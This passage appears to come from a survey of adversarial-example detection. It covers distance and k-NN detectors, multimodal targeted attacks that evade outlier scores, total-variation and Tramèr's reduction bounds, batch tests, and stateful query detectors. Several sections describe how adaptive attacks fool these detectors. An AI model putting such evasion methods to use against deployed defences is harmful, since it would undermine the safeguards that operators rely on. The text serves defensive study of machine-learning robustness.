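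| Model | Features attacked | Detector ignored | Detector targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Picture | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | Picture | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| ALBEF | Picture | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| ALBEF | Fused | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| TCL | Picture | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| TCL | Fused | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The k-NN score was nearly useless even against an attack that targeted the fused features without trying to evade the detector. It uses only the picture encoder's output, which this attack did not need to change much. On TCL its AUROC was 0.33, so attacked pictures usually scored lower than clean ones. The dimensionality score, which also uses the fused layers, reached 0.74 on ALBEF and 0.85 on TCL.

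The variety of the clean images may also affect detection. Against the fused attack on ALBEF in classification, the k-NN score had an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 but 0.52 on ImageNet, where a batch of 64 clean images contains few from any one of the 1,000 classes. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was only 0.76 on STL-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10.

When attackers targeted the detector, the k-NN score fell to 0.50–0.68 on Flickr30k and 0.68–0.74 on COCO. The dimensionality score usually withstood these attacks better, but on the CLIP vision transformer it fell from 0.99 to 0.32. *GeoDetect* concludes that its method remains robust to adaptive attacks, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. For ALBEF and TCL, the adaptive tests also used smaller batches of clean examples, so the detector's settings may explain some of the change there.

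The theoretical argument for the method doesn't rule out such failures. *GeoDetect* derives a theorem that an adversarial embedding sufficiently far off the manifold is, on average, farther from a random clean embedding than a clean one is. But a point can lie off the manifold and still be closer to the clean data, on average, than some clean points are. Suppose clean data lie evenly along a line 20 units long. A clean point at one end is on average 10 units from the others, while a point one unit off the middle of the line is only about 5.2 units from them.

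### Matching a caption while staying near ordinary pictures

In models that put several kinds of data in one space, such as pictures, text and sound, an attacker may want a picture to match unrelated text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, found two weaknesses in an earlier method, which they call the Illusion Attack. The method aims at one exact caption, so a picture altered to match "A photo of an elephant" came first in a search for that phrase but much lower for "A walking elephant". The altered picture was also an obvious outlier among pictures.

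Both weaknesses have a geometric cause. Picture and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions, and the distance between their averages is called the modality gap. An attack that moves a picture's embedding towards a text's embedding also moves it away from other pictures. Targeting several captions makes the match more general but moves the embedding even farther from other pictures.

The Proxy Targeted Attack aims at several plausible captions and penalizes distance from ordinary pictures related to the target. This is the usual objective for attacking a distance detector, with a group of captions in place of a class label. Without any filter, the attack succeeded in an average of 98.3% of classification attempts and 77.7% of retrieval attempts, even though the attacker didn't know the target's exact wording.

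To measure how unusual the altered inputs looked, they ranked each one by its outlier score, using 100 ordinary reference points. A rank of 1% means that the input was about the most unusual of all, so a higher rank is harder to detect. These are the average ranks on LanguageBind, one of the models they attacked:

| Outlier score | Illusion, classification | Proxy, classification | Illusion, retrieval | Proxy, retrieval |
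|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | 1.00% | 35.64% | 1.01% | 9.30% |
| Local outlier factor | 1.01% | 21.78% | 1.03% | 8.71% |
| Isolation forest | 1.00% | 71.29% | 1.10% | 3.07% |
| PCA | 1.00% | 28.71% | 1.07% | 6.18% |

(Principal component analysis, or PCA, scores an input by how badly the main directions of variation in the ordinary data reproduce it.)

In classification, a k-NN rank of 35.64% makes an input the 36th most unusual of 101, so a defender would have to flag over a third of ordinary inputs to catch an attack at that rank. In retrieval, altered inputs were much easier to detect. A filter that flags the most unusual 10% of inputs would catch one at the average k-NN rank of 9.30%, but a filter that flags 5% would miss it. Both filters would catch an input at the average isolation-forest rank. These averages don't show how many individual inputs would get through, though,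 and 100 points is a small reference set. With more reference points, ordinary inputs would have closer neighbours, which might make the altered ones stand out more.

### The trade-off between matching and hiding

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how well an attacker can do both at once. Let $\mu_S$ be the mean embedding of the ordinary pictures and $\sigma_S$ their total variance, summed over all coordinates. Let $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ be the same quantities for the texts that the attacker might need to match, and let $\Delta = \|\mu_T - \mu_S\|$ be the modality gap. The attacker chooses an embedding $v$ to minimise its average squared distance to the texts $t$, while its average squared distance to the pictures $s$ stays within an allowance $\beta$:

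$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\|v - t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|v - s\|^2 \le \beta$$

The average squared distance to a random point equals the squared distance to its mean plus its total variance. The constraint therefore keeps $v$ within $\sqrt{\beta - \sigma_S}$ of the average picture. The best choice is to go straight from there towards the average text and stop at the limit, or at the average text if that comes first. The smallest possible loss is

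$$\left(\max\left\{\Delta - \sqrt{\beta - \sigma_S},\ 0\right\}\right)^2 + \sigma_T$$

provided that $\beta \ge \sigma_S$. With a smaller allowance, no embedding satisfies the constraint.

Suppose the gap is 0.8 and both variances are 0.2.

| Allowance β | Distance the attacker can move | Remaining gap | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.84 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |

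With an allowance of 0.2, the attacker has to stay at the average picture. An allowance of 0.84 lets them reach the average text, and a larger one doesn't help because the remaining loss comes from variation among the texts.

The first small steps away from the ordinary pictures reduce the loss the most. Two random ordinary pictures have an average squared distance of $2\sigma_S$, or 0.4 in this example. An attacker whose input stays within that average squared distance of the pictures can still reduce the loss to about 0.32, roughly four-fifths of the possible improvement from 0.84 to 0.20.

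The theorem limits the average distance to all pictures, whereas a k-NN detector measures the distance to the nearest few. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues connect the two with the bound

$$r_k(v)^2 \le \frac{n}{n-k+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v - s_i\|^2$$

The bound holds because at least $n-k+1$ of the $n$ reference points are no closer than the $k$-th neighbour. With 100 reference points, $k = 10$ and an average squared distance of 0.4, the k-NN distance can be at most 0.66. If ordinary pictures form tight clusters and typically have a k-NN distance of 0.2, an embedding that meets the constraint could still be an obvious outlier.

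They also point out that the theorem lets the attacker choose any embedding. A real attacker has to produce the embedding by changing an image within a perturbation budget, and may not be able to reach the best one. The theorem therefore gives a lower limit on the loss under its distance constraint, but doesn't guarantee that an attack will reach that limit or pass a particular detector.

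## What a distance threshold can and cannot guarantee

The theorem of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues limits an attacker who wants to match a caption while staying near ordinary pictures. A more general limit applies to any detector, whatever it measures, and depends only on how much the attacker's inputs differ, as a group, from ordinary ones.

### The total variation limit

Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs and $Q$ the distribution of the attacker's inputs. Any detector flags some set $A$ of inputs, so its false-positive rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

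$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

The set that the detector flags can't do better than the best set, so

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

For example, a detector can catch 98% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% only if the total variation distance is at least 0.93. If the distance is zero, the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random.

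Suppose that a score takes only three values, with these frequencies:

| Score | Ordinary inputs | Attacker's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 40% |
| Medium | 25% | 35% |
| High | 5% | 25% |

Flagging only high scores gives a detection rate 20 percentage points above the false-positive rate. Flagging medium scores as well raises the difference to 30 points, because the detector then catches 60% of attacks but also flags 30% of ordinary inputs. This difference equals the total variation distance between the score distributions of attacks and ordinary inputs, since the detector now flags exactly the scores that are more common among attacks. No other rule based on this score can achieve a larger difference.

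A distance detector uses only the score, so how well it can separate ordinary from adversarial inputs is limited by the total variation distance between their score distributions. This can be much smaller than the distance between the input distributions. In the first section's example of faint grey pictures with the same feature as a stroke, the input distributions are at distance 1 because no ordinary picture looks like the attacker's, but the score distributions are at distance 0 because the scores are identical.

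### Ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong

Total variation distance can also be large when every attack is an ordinary input. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs. An attacker tries ordinary inputs on the classifier and submits only the ones it gets wrong. Finding each one takes about 100 tries. The classifier is wrong on all of the attacker's inputs but only 1% of ordinary inputs, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.99.

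The limit therefore allows an almost perfect detector, one that flags exactly the inputs the classifier gets wrong and so catches every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%. But these inputs all lie among the data. If errors are spread through the data the same way as correct answers, as they are on the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a distance detector set to flag 5% of ordinary inputs will flag 5% of the attacks.

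On real data, a model probably makes more errors on unusual inputs, so a distance detector would catch some of them. An attacker who knows how the detector scores inputs can discard those and submit only inputs that cause errors and score below the median.

A detector could do better only if it identified the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. With two classes, switching the labels of those inputs would then correct every error.

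Grosse and colleagues were right that misclassified inputs, as a group, must have a different distribution from correctly classified data. But two distributions can differ even when their inputs lie at the same distances from the normal data. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not intrinsic to them.

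### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a related result for attacks with a perturbation budget. Consider a model that either labels an input or rejects it. The model is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an ordinary input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone who has such a model can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works like this:

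1. Run the model on $\hat{x}$. If the model accepts it, output the model's label.
2. If the model rejects it, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the model accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat{x}$. The search will always find a point within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the model accepts, because $x$ itself is one. By the triangle inequality, any point it finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The model is robust at distance $\epsilon$, so its label for that accepted point must be correct.

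In a one-dimensional example, class A sits at 0, class B sits at 10, and a distance detector accepts any input within 1 of either. An input at 0 would have to move 9 units to be accepted as B, so the model is robust at distance 8.8. If an attacker moves the input from 0 to 4.4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches for accepted inputs within 4.4 of the rejected one, which covers the range from 0 to 8.8. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between 0 and 1 and belong to class A, so the classifier recovers the right label.

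Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two bits are flipped, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect the error. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The classifier is far too slow to use. With a neural network and thousands of pixel values, the second step is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

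Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input that has another input within $\epsilon/2$ that it labels differently. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, the midpoint of the move is within $\epsilon/2$ of both ends. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the altered input, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the altered input. The detector also rejects unaltered inputs on which the classifier isn't robust, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered data.

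### What the reduction implied for published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. He estimated each one's robust accuracy as at least

$$1 - (\text{false-positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{test error})$$

and compared it with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the perturbation budget. In 12 of the 14 cases, the reported results implied a classifier well beyond the best available. Three of the detectors measure density or distance in a network's features:

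| Detector | Data | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density around the predicted class | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis at every layer | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Tramèr thinks these detectors were probably much less robust than their results suggested. Otherwise, they contained a breakthrough in classification that nobody had noticed. Stronger attacks had already broken several of them, and most of the original tests used only a few fixed attacks.

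Some of the tests used adaptive attacks. A detector published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021 had a test error of 5% on CIFAR-10, and at a false-positive rate of 20% it missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 4. That implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%, but the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of only 2. On MNIST, the attack on the same detector had a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often replace one digit with another, so the attack in the test can't have been the strongest possible.

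Certified defences, such as those based on a Lipschitz bound, are a fairer test of the theorem because their robust accuracy is proven. A certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so the theorem implies that a slow detector exists with 39% at 8/255. A separate certified detector, fast enough to use, reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

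The theorem still allows detection to handle perturbations twice as large as classification can, which may be enough in some applications. A fast robust detector might also exist where no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts that extra computation would help much, because adversarial training (training a network on adversarial versions of its own training images) already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is with new images.

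The theorem requires a measure of size that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches, whose size is usually the number of adjacent pixels the attacker changes. It also doesn't apply to jailbreaks with no perturbation budget. The theorem assumes that the detector judges each input separately, so it may not apply to a detector that looks at several inputs together.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

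Even a detector that performs as well in deployment as in testing may be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 98% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 98 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 511 is an attack.

A stricter threshold helps, if the detection rate holds up:

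| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 98 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 98 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 98 | 8.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 98 | 49.5% |

The table is optimistic because it keeps the detection rate at 98% throughout. To set a threshold for a 0.01% false-positive rate by ranking the scores of ordinary inputs, the defender also needs to hold out at least 9,999 of them. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest score, so one odd input can shift it a lot.

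The right false-alarm rate depends on how much work each alarm creates. Asking users to retake a photograph for 50,000 of every million inputs may be acceptable, but having a person investigate that many cases usually isn't.

### Neighbours in adversarially trained features

Feature-matching attacks work because a small change to an image can move its features a long way. Adversarial training reduces this movement. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) used features from a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on ImageNet for novelty detection, in which the detector stores images of one kind and has to flag images of any other kind. It gave each image a k-NN score, the sum of the distances from its features to those of the $k$ nearest stored images.

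The attack targeted the score directly. It altered outliers to lower their scores and ordinary images to raise theirs, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 2/255 for the larger images. These are the AUROCs under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks:

| Data | Standard features, no attack | Standard features, attack | Robust features, no attack | Robust features, attack |
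|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.960 | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.952 |
| Head CT scans | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.890 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.000 | 0.897 | 0.606 |
| Covid-19 scans | 0.922 | 0.141 | 0.721 | 0.548 |
| MVTecAD (industrial products) | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.716 | 0.288 |

An AUROC of zero means that every altered outlier scored lower than every altered ordinary image. The robust features do much better than that, but only the MNIST and perhaps the head scan results look good enough to use. In a harder test, the detector stored images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes and had to flag images from CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 0.766 without an attack and 0.402 with one.

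Most of the benefit seems to come from the features. On CIFAR-10, fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the same features scored 0.603 under attack, almost the same as the neighbour score. The test is harsher than many real cases because the attack also altered the ordinary images, whereas a real attacker usually controls only their own inputs.

A more basic limitation is that the study tested disguised outliers, not ordinary images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. If small changes barely move the features, then slightly altering an ordinary photograph to fool a separate, less robust classifier would barely change the detector's score.

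### Replacing an image by its neighbours

A defender can also use the neighbours to correct an input instead of rejecting it. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) looked up each image's 50 nearest neighbours in a huge collection of web images, classified them and averaged the results, giving more weight to neighbours with a clear label. Even if an attack has pushed an image off the data manifold, its neighbours should still lie on it because they are real photographs.

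Replacing an input with a stored photograph resembles Tramèr's slow classifier, which also replaces a suspicious input with an acceptable one nearby. But stored photographs usually lie much farther from the input than the perturbation budget, so his proof doesn't cover this method.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attacker did not know about the defence and changed each image by 6% of its $L_2$ norm. The attacker computed these changes on the same ResNet-50 in one test and on a smaller ResNet-18 in the other.

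| Images searched | No attack | Attack from same network | Attack from other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 1 billion with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

The billion images with relevant hashtags worked better than 50 billion random ones, though the larger collection also used more heavily compressed features. Each doubling of a collection raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so every further gain of that size requires doubling the collection again.

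Dubey and colleagues then designed attacks on the search itself. One of these alters an image so that its features move away from those of its current neighbours. The defence gave only limited protection when the attacker had the defender's database and network. It remained effective when the attacker and defender had different sets of 500 million images, but accuracy fell quickly as the overlap between the sets grew.

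The web-scale search paper acknowledges that relying on a secret database is insecure against an attacker who knows everything, but argues that few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. That may be too hopeful, because Carlini and Wagner evaded a density detector with a small separate sample of the data, and Borji's attacks passed a second detector fitted to different images. The attack on the web-scale search tries to move an image's features away from particular stored images, so it matters how many of those images the attacker also has. An attack that moved the features towards a dense region of another class might not need the same images. The attacks also ran for only ten steps, so longer ones might be more effective.

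### Testing batches

A defender who tests many inputs together can detect differences too small to see in a single input. Grosse and colleagues compared batches of inputs with the training data using the maximum mean discrepancy. Their test needed 10 adversarial inputs to detect one attack on MNIST and 100 to detect another. Even with 500, it missed a decision-tree attack that changes about one pixel.

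Harmless changes could also produce larger discrepancies than attacks. On batches of 1,000 MNIST digits, the discrepancy was 0.105 for unaltered digits, 0.603 for digits attacked with a strong version of the fast gradient sign method, and 1.021 for blurred digits. A new camera with a slightly soft lens might therefore trigger a false alarm.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reduced the batch size considerably. It combines two statistics. One compares the spread of features in the batch and the reference set, and the other compares how each input's features vary when the defender adds random noise. To set the threshold, the test pools the batch with the reference images, shuffles them into new groups many times and recomputes the statistic for each shuffle. It flags the batch if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. A clean batch from the same source as the reference set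 then has at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

They tested batches of CIFAR-10 images altered by at most 4/255. The table gives the share of fully adversarial batches that each test flagged. SAMMD, an earlier test, applies the maximum mean discrepancy to the network's features.

| Batch size | SAMMD, PGD attack | USAD, PGD attack | USAD, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2% | 100% | 81.8% |
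| 20 | 48.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 100% | 100% |

Combining the two statistics made the test harder to evade. When an attacker targeted only the spread statistic, that statistic's detection rate on batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%. Another attack might do better against the combined test, as Kaya and colleagues' attack did against earlier batch tests.

An attacker can also make detection less likely by mixing attacks with ordinary traffic. USAD flagged 90% of batches of 50 inputs when 20 were attacks, but only 35% when 10 were. The spread statistic alone flagged 78% of the batches with 10 attacks, so the combination that resists adaptive attacks performed worse there than the spread statistic alone.

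Zhou and colleagues note that a vanishing share of attacks makes a batch effectively indistinguishable from clean data. The total variation limit gives a figure for this. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the traffic is adversarial and the attacks arrive at random. A batch of $m$ inputs contains no attack with probability $(1-\lambda)^m$, and it is then no different from a clean batch. So for any test,

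$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - (1-\lambda)^m$$

where the detection rate is the share of all batches from this traffic that the test flags. With 100 attacks in a million inputs and batches of 50, the right-hand side is 0.5%. Even a perfect test could flag this traffic only half a percentage point more often than clean traffic. To raise the limit to 50%, the batch would need about 6,900 inputs, and no real test is likely to reach it, because it would have to notice a single attack among thousands of ordinary inputs. A million inputs also make 20,000 batches of 50, so a 5% false-positive rate means 1,000 false alarms.

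Batch tests are most useful against an attacker who sends many adversarial inputs in the same batch. But an alarm doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial, so the defender has to investigate the whole batch or switch to another defence.

### Distance between successive queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model may have to search for a small change that fools it by submitting slightly altered versions of an image, often thousands of them, and watching how the answer changes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) therefore reverses the usual distance test. Its detector stores each account's past queries and flags a new query if it is too close to them.

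An encoder turns each query into 256 numbers. It is trained to place an image near rotated, shifted or brightened copies of itself. The score is the average distance from the new query to its 50 nearest past queries. The threshold flags 0.1% of queries when a user submits the CIFAR-10 training images in random order. After each detection, the system clears the stored queries and can ban the account.

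They tested two attacks that use only the model's predicted label. One estimates the gradient from many nearby queries, and the other moves along the decision boundary in small steps.

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary following | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |

The last column follows from the other two. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, and it repeatedly caught both attacks almost as soon as it could. Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the defence works only if opening hundreds of accounts costs the attacker more than the adversarial image is worth.

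Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by randomly transforming each query, for example by rotating or brightening it. This moved the queries farther apart but usually didn't change their label. The gradient-estimation attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average with every transformation.

The detector can't catch an attacker who builds the adversarial image on a substitute network and submits it once. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the detector also resets after each detection, so it catches only a small share of an attack's queries and is vulnerable to a persistent attacker with many cheap accounts. *Blacklight* instead compares short fingerprints of queries from all users and rejects queries whose fingerprints match too closely.

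More generally, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that attackers can learn something about the threshold from every rejection. Their attacks use this to keep queries just far enough apart to avoid detection. The best versions raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100% on several datasets against four defences, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected none of the paper's attacks on ImageNet.

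A defender could require more distance between queries, but would then flag more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rate for a given false-positive rate. The 0.1% false-positive rate in the original test came from unrelated images in random order, whereas real users often send several shots of the same scene, and a fixed camera sends almost identical frames all day.

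*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tries to separate such users from attackers by also checking how the model's outputs change over time. The method relies on the assumption that outputs for clean frames are independent of one another, unlike those for an attacker's queries. This assumption seems doubtful for a camera pointed at a slowly changing scene, where one frame's output is a good predictor of the next.
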